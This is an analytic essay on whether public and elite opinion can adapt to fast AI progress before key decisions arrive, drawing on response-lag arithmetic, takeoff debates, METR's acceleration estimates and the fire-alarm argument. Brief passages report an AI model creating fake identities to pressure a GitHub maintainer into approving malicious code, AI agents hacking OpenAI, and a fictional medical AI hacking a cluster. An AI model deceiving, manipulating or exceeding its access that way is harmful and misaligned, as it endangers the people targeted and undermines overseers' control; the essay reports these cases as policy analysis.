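# Whether Public and Elite Opinion Can Adapt Before Rapid AI Advances Force Major Decisions

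## What does it mean for opinion to adapt in time?

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) is what ordinary citizens believe and want, which researchers usually measure with surveys. Elite opinion is what is believed and wanted by people with unusual influence over decisions, such as officials, legislators, company leaders, leading researchers, and prominent commentators. Both help shape how governments treat a new technology, and both take time to form, but AI may leave less time than usual. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei (2026) notes that AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, while Congress can need several years to act. Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic, and wants Congress to pass particular laws, but the mismatch in speed doesn't depend on his position or his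 proposals.

The worry is about a capability jump, a rise in what AI systems can do that is large relative to the time people have to notice it and respond. After a jump, somebody has to make major decisions quickly, whether or not citizens and officials have informed views. A company may have to decide whether to release a very capable model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, nobody can recall the copies. The company may also have to decide whether to let AI systems run AI research, so that they do a growing share of the work of producing better AI systems (recursive self-improvement). It can do that gradually and internally, without any public event that would prompt people to object.

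Treaties may also face this problem, even though diplomats take years over them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that some agreements are only possible early. The United States and China could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, while neither knows which of them will build it first. Once one of them has built it, that country has little reason to sign. The best time for a treaty may therefore come before most voters have heard of the issue.

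### What counts as adapting

Opinion has adapted in time if it has changed enough, and accurately enough, to guide a decision before anyone makes it. It can fall short in several ways. People may know that AI has changed but have false beliefs about how. They may have the facts right but no settled preference about what to do. Or they may have a clear preference but be unwilling to act on it if that means changing their vote, paying more tax or giving up a commercial lead.

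Even recognizing that something has changed can be difficult. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "boiling the frog" problem, in which people may never agree that something serious is under way if each advance is modest, even though every advance made the news.

It is hard to check whether beliefs about AI are accurate at the moment when it matters, because many of them concern the future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, which published the survey. It found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, puts the samples at 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and adds that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do today. At least one group must be badly wrong about the future, but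 the survey can't be used to determine which.

People's beliefs about AI don't determine which policies they want either. More than half of the Anthropic staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of the work they do now, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. These forecasts don't show what they would want done about it. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI could favour retraining, a new tax, a ban or nothing at all, and may give different answers to different pollsters until politicians and neighbours have thoroughly debated the options.

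Willingness to act can also develop before the rest. Amodei interprets public hostility to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. He heads an AI company and so has reasons to prefer that interpretation. If he is right, though, some citizens are already willing to act, but they are focusing on electricity bills and building permits, which have little bearing on which models a company releases or how it tests them.

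### Why the public and the elite need separate verdicts

The claim that society has woken up to AI could be true of legislators and false of voters, or the reverse. Buttigieg (2025), a former US transportation secretary, specified whom he meant in *We Are Still Underreacting on AI*. He wrote that "we" were dangerously underprepared, meaning American society in general but also "the political and policy world in particular", including the Democratic Party.

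The two kinds of opinion move at different speeds. Scheffer, Westley and Brock (2003), in *Slow Response of Societies to New Problems*, studied mainly environmental harms and found that scientists and others on the front line can recognise a problem long before society in general agrees that something should be done. They attribute the delay partly to the way people judge complicated problems, which is to rely on the attitudes of those around them, so each person waits for the others.

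Elite and public opinion also affect decisions differently. A chief executive can release a model on the advice of a few colleagues. Citizens mostly act indirectly, by changing what politicians think voters will tolerate. A US treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, so legislators' opinions matter directly and voters' opinions matter through them. An informed public would therefore be little help with a release decision that a company makes within days, while an informed company may be little help with a treaty.

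Members of the elite also learn at different times. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that remarkably few key decision-makers had taken in the possibility of an intelligence explosion, their term for AI progress that feeds on itself. By 2026 Amodei saw many policymakers becoming more open to action, but still judged their early measures at least a year behind the technology. Employees of AI companies presumably noticed the possibility before March 2025, but they have careers and shares at stake and may not judge it well.

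### Adding up the delay

The response lag is the time between a change in the facts and a policy that takes effect because of it. It has five steps. People notice the change, form a view of it, and prioritize it over other concerns. Then somebody with authority makes a decision, and officials or companies carry it out. Adaptation covers only the first three steps, so a government can still be years from a working rule even when the public is fully informed.

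Scheffer and colleagues give reasons for delay at most of these points. People take longer to notice a problem that is unlike anything they have experienced. Hormone-disrupting industrial chemicals, for example, did damage for a long time before anyone detected it. People also take longer to form a view when a credible authority plays the problem down. The public agenda has room for only so many problems at once, so not every problem gets priority. Decisions come late where there is no central authority or where powerful groups profit from the status quo.

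Suppose an AI capability doubles every six months and a surprising new model appears in month zero. The durations below are invented to show the arithmetic. Timetables for real laws vary, and some are much longer.

| Step | Invented duration | Months elapsed at the end | Capability (month zero = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Notice | 2 months | 2 | 1.3 |
| Form a view | 4 months | 6 | 2 |
| Make it a priority | 6 months | 12 | 4 |
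| Decide | 12 months | 24 | 16 |
| Put into effect | 12 months | 36 | 64 |

The last column is 2^(months elapsed / 6), so it doubles every six months and reaches 64 after three years. The systems that the rule eventually has to govern are therefore 32 times as capable as the ones people had formed a view of by month six.

For this to mean anything, capability needs a unit. One candidate is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in early 2025 that this length had been doubling about every seven months for machine-learning tasks, so six is a plausible choice. By this measure, models that could complete one-hour tasks at the start can complete 64-hour tasks, about eight working days, when the rule takes effect. They aren't necessarily 64 times as dangerous, but a rule that lists particular abilities to test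 for would probably be out of date by then, while one that simply requires tests before release might still work quite well.

Faster opinion would remove only part of the delay. If the public and officials noticed, understood and cared instantly, the lag in the example would fall from 36 months to 24, and capability would still grow sixteenfold in that time. Halving every step would cut the lag to 18 months and the growth to eightfold. To keep growth to a single doubling, all five steps together would have to fit into six months. Adding up the steps somewhat overstates the delay, because in practice they overlap. For example, a legislator can draft a bill while voters are still making up their minds.

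In the example, opinion finishes adapting in month twelve. If a company must decide in month nine whether to release the next model, it decides without guidance from that adapted opinion, even if the eventual law is good.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Forming views before the capability exists would give people more time, but it is difficult for reasons David Collingridge explained in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. As Croy (1996) describes the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, they don't know enough to justify changing it. By the time they do, in Collingridge's phrase, "control has become costly and slow".

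Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time these harms were clear decades later, so much else depended on cars that changing them meant changing many other things. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, gives a reason for the early ignorance: a young technology is still changing, and its effects only become evident as people turn it into products, spread them widely and build them into social and economic life.

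AI policy has its own version of this problem, which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts. Governments that act too slowly may expose citizens to harm, while those that act without technical understanding risk acting badly, according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*.

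Collingridge thought control was still possible, and advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large, capital-intensive installations. Frontier AI seems hard to reconcile with that last remedy, because companies train it in enormous data centres.

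Croy objects that easy correction costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. A planner in 1908 who couldn't foresee air pollution couldn't have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring it. If early ignorance were as complete as Collingridge supposed, his remedy would rely on guesswork as much as any other plan. Croy answers that knowledge comes by degrees. Nobody could predict everything about the electric car in 1990, but people could predict far more about it than anyone could about the car in 1908. So there is usually a period when people know something about a technology's effects and can still change them.

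Amodei's account of Anthropic's policy fits this picture. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might eventually help produce biological weapons, but could not say what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. It therefore backed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, and waited for better evidence before asking for binding standards. By 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. This approach is a reasonable use of the middle stretch if the stretch is long enough. With cars it lasted decades, but a capability jump could cut it to months, and opinion would have to go through all of its steps in that time.

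### A century in a decade

To illustrate such compression, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

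If everything sped up equally, the speedup wouldn't matter, because Kennedy could think as much in 20 minutes as he did in the original hours. The trouble comes when some things stay at their old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version of the scenario, in which technology follows its historical course but every human being is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People still learn, argue and vote, but they have a tenth of the time to do it.

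Calvin Coolidge began a four-year presidential term in March 1925. On the compressed timetable, he would have taken the oath before the discovery of penicillin and left office a few months before the moon landing. American voters would have had two national elections in between, in 1926 and 1928, to express a view on nuclear weapons, computers and the other developments of those decades.

The thought experiment shows that faster technology can worsen decisions even if nobody becomes less careful or clever. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that the fast decade would turn out worse overall than the slow century, and the thought experiment depends on some large assumptions.

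The biggest assumption is the tenfold speed-up. They estimate that the research effort supplied by AI was growing about 25-fold a year, against roughly 4% for human researchers, and that total research effort would need to grow about 600-fold over a decade to deliver a century's progress. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers. They need that large margin because laboratory experiments and drug trials can't be done as fast as thinking. They also assume that no agreement slows AI down. How soon such a period might start, and how abruptly, is a separate question.

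Another assumption is that institutions keep their normal speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that AI advisers could help decision-makers significantly, but they expect human brains and fixed schedules to remain the bottleneck. Governments sometimes move much faster in an emergency than their schedules suggest, so this assumption is probably a little pessimistic, at least for officials. It seems closer to the truth for the public, who have jobs and families and lack emergency powers.

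The thought experiment also doesn't distinguish inventing things from living with them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but were still "normal" in their sense, and reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. Electricity took decades to reach most homes and factories. If AI's effects arrive at a similar pace, laboratories could produce a century's worth of discoveries while ordinary life changes much more slowly, and citizens would have years to form views about AI at work or in schools. They would not have years to form views about whether a company should let its models run its research, because the company faces that choice as soon as the models can do the work.

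## How much warning would a jump in AI capability give?

How much time people have to form opinions depends partly on how long takeoff lasts. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years. But AI companies keep some of their most capable systems to themselves, and people can't respond to advances they don't know about. Citizens could therefore get much less warning than the length of takeoff suggests, and less than company leaders get.

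### Fast and slow takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described how a fast jump could happen in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. A small project would build an AI that is good at designing AI. The AI would improve its own design, the improved version would be even better at designing AI, and the process would repeat. Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and to leave one project's system far ahead of every other in the world. Until then the system might look unremarkable, so outsiders would have no reason to watch it. One argument for this view is that evolution produced human brains that resemble chimpanzee brains and are only three or four times as large, yet only humans do science. A modest change in design might therefore produce an enormous change in ability.

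Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued against a sudden jump in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff speeds*. He wrote that before anyone has AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will have AI that is mediocre at it. Mediocre AI is already worth money, so companies will build and sell it. He thought the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans was weak evidence for a similar jump in AI, because evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science and could easily leave large gains untouched. AI developers want useful systems at every step, so they are less likely to miss such gains.

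Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% annual growth, roughly the recent pace, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. People would notice growth that fast in their jobs and in shops, even if they read nothing about AI. Whether they would act on it is a separate dispute, in which Yudkowsky takes the pessimistic side with his "no fire alarm" argument.

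"Slow" is a relative term, though. Suppose growth only just meets Christiano's definition, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Period | Time to double | Annual growth rate | World output at the end (start = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Years 0 to 4 | 4 years | 19% | 2 |
| Years 4 to 6 | 2 years | 41% | 4 |
| Years 6 to 7 | 1 year | 100% | 8 |
| Years 7 to 7.5 | 6 months | 300% | 16 |

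If a government responds to conditions at the end of year four with the three-year lag from the earlier invented example, it acts at the end of year seven. By then the economy is four times as large as it was at the end of year four, and the next doubling will take six months. The doublings after year four take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on, for a total of four years, so on paper they would all happen within a single US presidential term that began at the end of year four. A real economy would hit physical limits first, and a slow takeoff could be gentler than this one. But even in a scenario people call slow, institutions that take years to act could fall badly behind.

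The definition also relies on economic output, which is the wrong measure for some decisions. Output rises when people use AI, not when a laboratory builds it. If a company built superintelligence next year and other businesses needed a decade to make use of it, capability would take off quickly but output would rise slowly. A company's decision about whether to let its models run research depends on capability, and the company might face that decision while the economy was still growing at 3%.

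So far, events have partly supported both men. Companies have sold each generation of mediocre AI, as Christiano expected, and they train it in huge data centres rather than in small projects. Yet world economic growth is far below 19%, and AI already seems to be speeding up AI research inside at least one company.

### The pace in late 2026

The main evidence for that speed-up is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. METR staff spent over eleven weeks working at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

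METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

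METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, was not the cause. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers described early signs that it soon might.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence alone supports some acceleration but doesn't establish whether it is slight or nearly threefold. A reader has to trust METR's judgment to accept the figure of "about twice". That seems fairly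 reasonable, since METR disclosed its conflicts of interest and the limits on what it could publish, but Congress or a foreign government may want more.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, which a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted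 assessment, thought the observed figures already met the threshold.

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on individual researchers. Capability depends on how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently the company uses it. If computing power grows no faster than before, efficiency has to provide the whole speed-up. Cotra estimates that efficiency must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if computing power used to supply between a third and a half of the growth, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding efficiencies takes both labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple economic model, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Since the easy ideas go first, the multiple of labour needed now might be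 about ten. Anthropic staff informally put it at about twelve.

These numbers are uncertain. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started instead from the fact that Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line was as good as before, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, but some colleagues disagreed.

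If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Others doubt that it will compound so quickly, including Naam (2026), who made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, before METR's figures came out. Even a much more conservative forecast could leave too little time. A one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is still a chance of one within little more than two years, which is less than the three-year response lag in the earlier example.

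A three-year delay would be more harmful if capability doubled every three months instead of every six, even if the pace then held steady. Capability would grow 4,096-fold during the delay rather than 64-fold.

### Progress that outsiders can't see

The acceleration of Anthropic's research began around October 2025, and the public got a detailed outside estimate of it 13 months later. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from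 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Some of that delay was unavoidable, because nobody can measure a year's progress before the year is over. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7 in the documents that accompany its models. But few citizens read those documents.

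Unreleased models account for much of the gap. According to Mowshowitz, the scores of internal models rule out the view that Anthropic made one step forward with its model Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, though someone who looked only at public models could argue for it. Companies can also run their own models with far more computing power than customers can afford, so they may get better results from the same model.

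Safety concerns could widen this gap. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that the power of AI was outgrowing human control dangerously fast. In the story's opening lines, reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), the sources say that many employees no longer believe the internal models can be released safely. Anonymous accounts of internal debates don't establish how capable these models are, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. If the accounts are right, though, a company that withholds a dangerous model protects the public from its misuse but also deprives the public of the clearest evidence that the model exists, and the company could still use it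 for research.

Progress in a specialised field is hard to see even when the model is public. A person who asks a chatbot about recipes and tax forms may find this year's model much like last year's, even if it is far better at planning experiments on neural networks. Experts have trouble too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models and found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. One reason is that models come close to the maximum score on existing tests, after which a large improvement can look the same as a small one.

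Slow adoption also hides progress. If hospitals, schools and offices take years to reorganise around a new model, their patients, pupils and customers won't experience what it can do until then. Slow adoption gives society extra time to deal with problems that arise through use, but for decisions inside AI companies, it mostly delays when people notice what the models can do.

The public will probably get much less warning than the elite. A chief executive can see an internal model's scores as soon as staff run the tests. Legislators could learn a good deal if they insisted. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which might let members see what METR could not publish. Voters have to rely on leaks, company statements and whatever outside evaluators are allowed to publish.

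### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case that society will have time to adapt anyway. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, because a technology has to go through four stages and each limits how fast it can spread. The first stage is the invention of new methods, such as large language models, and the second is turning those methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and finally they change how they work to make good use of them. Narayanan's slides on the essay illustrate the stages with programming. The model is the invention, and a code editor built on it is the product. Early adopters write simple apps with the editor, and much later people might come to expect software made just for them.

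The last stage tends to be the slowest. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors saw little gain until decades later, when they had rearranged buildings and jobs around electric power. Organisations also have good reason to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and researchers later found that it missed about two thirds of cases. Invention can be slow too, because developers can learn some things only by trying a system in the real world. Makers of self-driving cars needed years on the road because learning faster would have caused crashes they could not accept.

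Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm whatever its source. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They present this as the median outcome and don't claim certainty.

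If they are right, voters will have years to judge AI from experience. But the fast view they dispute combines three claims, which Williams (2026) separates in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will then transform the world almost immediately. Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt the rapid transformation. It is a much weaker guide to what happens inside an AI company, which can adopt its own models the day they work.

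Adoption has been quicker than a timescale of decades might suggest. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. If that rate held for a full year, revenue would have grown about 120-fold in three years. Customers evidently find AI worth paying for, but revenue doesn't show whether they have reorganised their work around it, the stage Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take longest.

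A more serious difficulty for the idea that society gets time is that a single system in one place can cause some harms without wide adoption. Bot Mutiny reports that during a UK government test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real person, who maintained a project on the software-sharing site GitHub, into approving malicious code. The testers found no evidence of real-world harm, so this is evidence only of what such a system might do. Still, the model did not need to be widely used to attempt it. Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly recommend that defenders strengthen likely targets against such attacks instead of relying on the models to refuse. But defenders need time too, and they can't prepare well for abilities they don't know about.

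The critique *ai is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this would not mean AI will keep behaving like past technologies. A legal scholar reviewing the original essay for Jotwell notes that its case for slow diffusion gives no reason to delay laws on the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

Narayanan has since made explicit, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan argued that even then, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

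In a note on a chart of automation inside Anthropic, Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, and that automating tasks does not automate the whole process, let alone speed up progress or set off an intelligence explosion. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers, and users have not clearly gained. The same may happen in research. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and AI could make this worse if everyone gets ideas from similar models. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will still do the work between tasks that nobody can specify exactly. By contrast, Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data, quoted by Mowshowitz, has Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027.

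METR's assessment weakens one step in Narayanan's argument, because automation at Anthropic does seem to have produced faster progress, at least on benchmarks. It doesn't weaken the later steps, since faster progress can continue for years without turning into an explosion, and METR was unsure how far the benchmark gains carry over to real-world ability.

Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck because it gives people enough points at which to oversee the work. Fully autonomous self-improvement could remove that bottleneck, so Narayanan thinks it would be better to regulate such self-improvement than the size of a model's training run. The time that slow adoption gives society therefore depends partly on whether AI companies keep people involved in their research. They could stop without releasing a product or telling anyone outside.

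## Does society react to danger by itself, or does it need an accident first?

People outside the AI companies have to judge the danger from whatever signs reach them, such as an expert's warning, a startling new model or an accident. Yudkowsky thinks no sign will ever be clear enough for people to agree that it is time to act. Others reply that people usually act when a danger is serious, and that forecasters keep underestimating this response. Two alarming events in 2026 provide some evidence on who is right.

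### The fire-alarm argument

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, someone reacted in only three of eight groups. If each student had been as likely to react as a student alone, and had decided independently, someone would have reacted in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

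Yudkowsky argues that the students don't react because nobody wants to look panicky. Each one stays outwardly calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm gets people to leave, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, will produce smoke that is "always going to be arguable", but no alarm. Even the people closest to a technology misjudge it. Two years before he helped build a working aeroplane, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, and three years before Enrico Fermi produced a uranium chain reaction, he was 90% confident that it was impossible. People outside the leading project know even less. If a computer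 does something impressive, sceptics can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked, as people largely did with chess after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AI researchers can't use their own experience as an alarm either, because work at the frontier feels difficult however advanced the field is.

Yudkowsky was mainly addressing people who wanted to postpone AI safety research until AGI looked close, but the test he suggests would work equally well for officials. The test is to imagine that everyone on Earth gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agreed that a certain policy was the right response. If you would then support the policy without nervousness, your present hesitation is probably about what other people think, and more evidence won't remove it.

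He also doubts that a clear shock would help. His "law of continued failure" is that an institution incompetent enough to cause a gross failure will usually mishandle the aftermath too. A country that uses a nine-digit number as the password to everyone's bank account will not become good at security after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers.

Nine years later, some of his details look wrong. He expected the heads of major AI groups to keep publishing articles against fears of extinction until almost the end. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August 2026 all the frontier companies had signed a letter in favour of "pacing" AI. He thought that any general panic would be a coincidence, perhaps set off by a Hollywood film, but the alarm of 2026 was about what real AI systems had done. He also wrote that it might become acceptable to call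 AGI ten years away only very shortly before it arrived. Plenty of respectable people now expect it sooner than that, which will count against him if AGI does not arrive soon.

His main claim has held up better, since people still disagree about what the signs mean. His argument is weaker where it assumes that disagreement leads to inaction. In the smoke experiment, three groups reacted without an alarm, and governments regularly act on dangers that some experts dispute. Governments can also worry about a model that can break into banks without agreeing that AGI is near.

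### Sleepwalk bias

A year before Yudkowsky's essay, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) argued that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. Schubert calls this error sleepwalk bias, because the forecasters imagine people sleepwalking into catastrophe. Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution. Others predicted resource shortages, environmental collapse, and chaos when computers' clocks reached the year 2000. Schubert thinks that in most of these cases disaster was possible, but people acted with determination and ingenuity to prevent it.

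He gives two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. "There will be a disaster unless we act" is a warning, but it has little force because everyone knows that somebody will act. The prediction "There will probably be a disaster" is more frightening, so it is more useful to someone who wants action, but it turns out to be false if people then prevent the disaster.

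Schubert gives this as a reason to worry somewhat less, though other reasons could outweigh it. He adds that optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating, if people who believe them stop trying.

The evidence for the bias is a list of examples, and readers who commented on the essay responded with counterexamples. In 1914 diplomats had over a month to prevent a world war and failed. The *Titanic* took more than two and a half hours to sink, yet many lifeboats left partly empty. Traders before the 2008 financial crisis trusted the authorities to prevent a collapse. Schubert replied that he had claimed only that people sleepwalk into disaster less often than others expect. But some of the disasters that people supposedly averted might not have happened anyway. Neither side had a representative sample of predicted disasters, which would be needed to settle the question.

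The exchange led Schubert to add something more useful, a list of five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. One is that the disaster comes too fast for anyone to react, which is true of a capability jump almost by definition. Sleepwalking is also more likely when it is unclear whether the disaster will happen, or when the relevant people can't easily observe it. Schubert mentions AGI as a possible example, and the gap between companies' internal and public models makes it a better one.

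Another condition is that the danger is visible but doesn't outweigh more immediate concerns, especially for voters. This one is harder to judge. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which about eight in ten US adults called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people can call many things important at once, and respondents didn't have to choose between AI and the price of food.

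Sleepwalking is also more likely when people are in conflict or each hopes that someone else will bear the burden. AI companies compete with each other, and the United States competes with China. These rivalries exist with or without a jump, but a jump increases the reward for being ahead. Finally, sleepwalking is more likely if the problem turns out to be technically harder than people thought. A jump doesn't guarantee this, and nobody yet knows how hard it will be to control much more capable systems.

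A jump by its nature meets two of the five conditions, the world already meets the one about rivalry, and a jump may meet the other two as well. Schubert suspects that people's predictions of sleepwalking vary too little from case to case, so they are too gloomy about slow, visible dangers and sometimes too cheerful about fast, hidden ones. If that is right, sleepwalk bias is a good reason for optimism about problems like job losses spread over twenty years, but a poor one when a company makes a decision in private over a few weeks.

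### Barnett's forecast

In November 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a similar case about AI. He wrote that many stories about AI risk relied on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which nobody outside a small community notices the danger or does much about it. One of his examples was a 2022 story by Marius Hobbhahn, in which the public forgets incidents such as a medical AI hacking a large computing cluster as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills, but would expect worse to follow from a new technology that grows more powerful every year.

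Schubert and Barnett were right on this point. On 30 September 2026, Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI deception-testing company Apollo Research, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about a real hack by AI agents. Senators were still asking about the hack ten weeks after the news broke. "These are our warning shots," Hobbhahn told them, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

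Barnett's own evidence came from 2023. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI safety, and Britain had organised an international summit. Leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and Congress was holding hearings. AI had done little harm by then and barely affected the economy. Barnett inferred that people had reacted to impressive language models, without needing a disaster or much help from activists. He expected regulation to become stricter and broader as the models improved. He even predicted that governments would adopt roughly the rules that mainstream AI safety researchers would write if they were in charge.

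The executive order turned out to be weak evidence for this, because Barnett had read one administration's decision as society's response. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026 he signed a new one letting companies voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government review before release. PPC Land notes how closely this resembles the mandatory arrangement he had abolished. For more than a year in between, federal policy was "totally hands-off", in the words of the law firm Paul, Weiss. Models improved enormously over that period, so by Barnett's reasoning the rules should have tightened, but they loosened because a different president had taken office.

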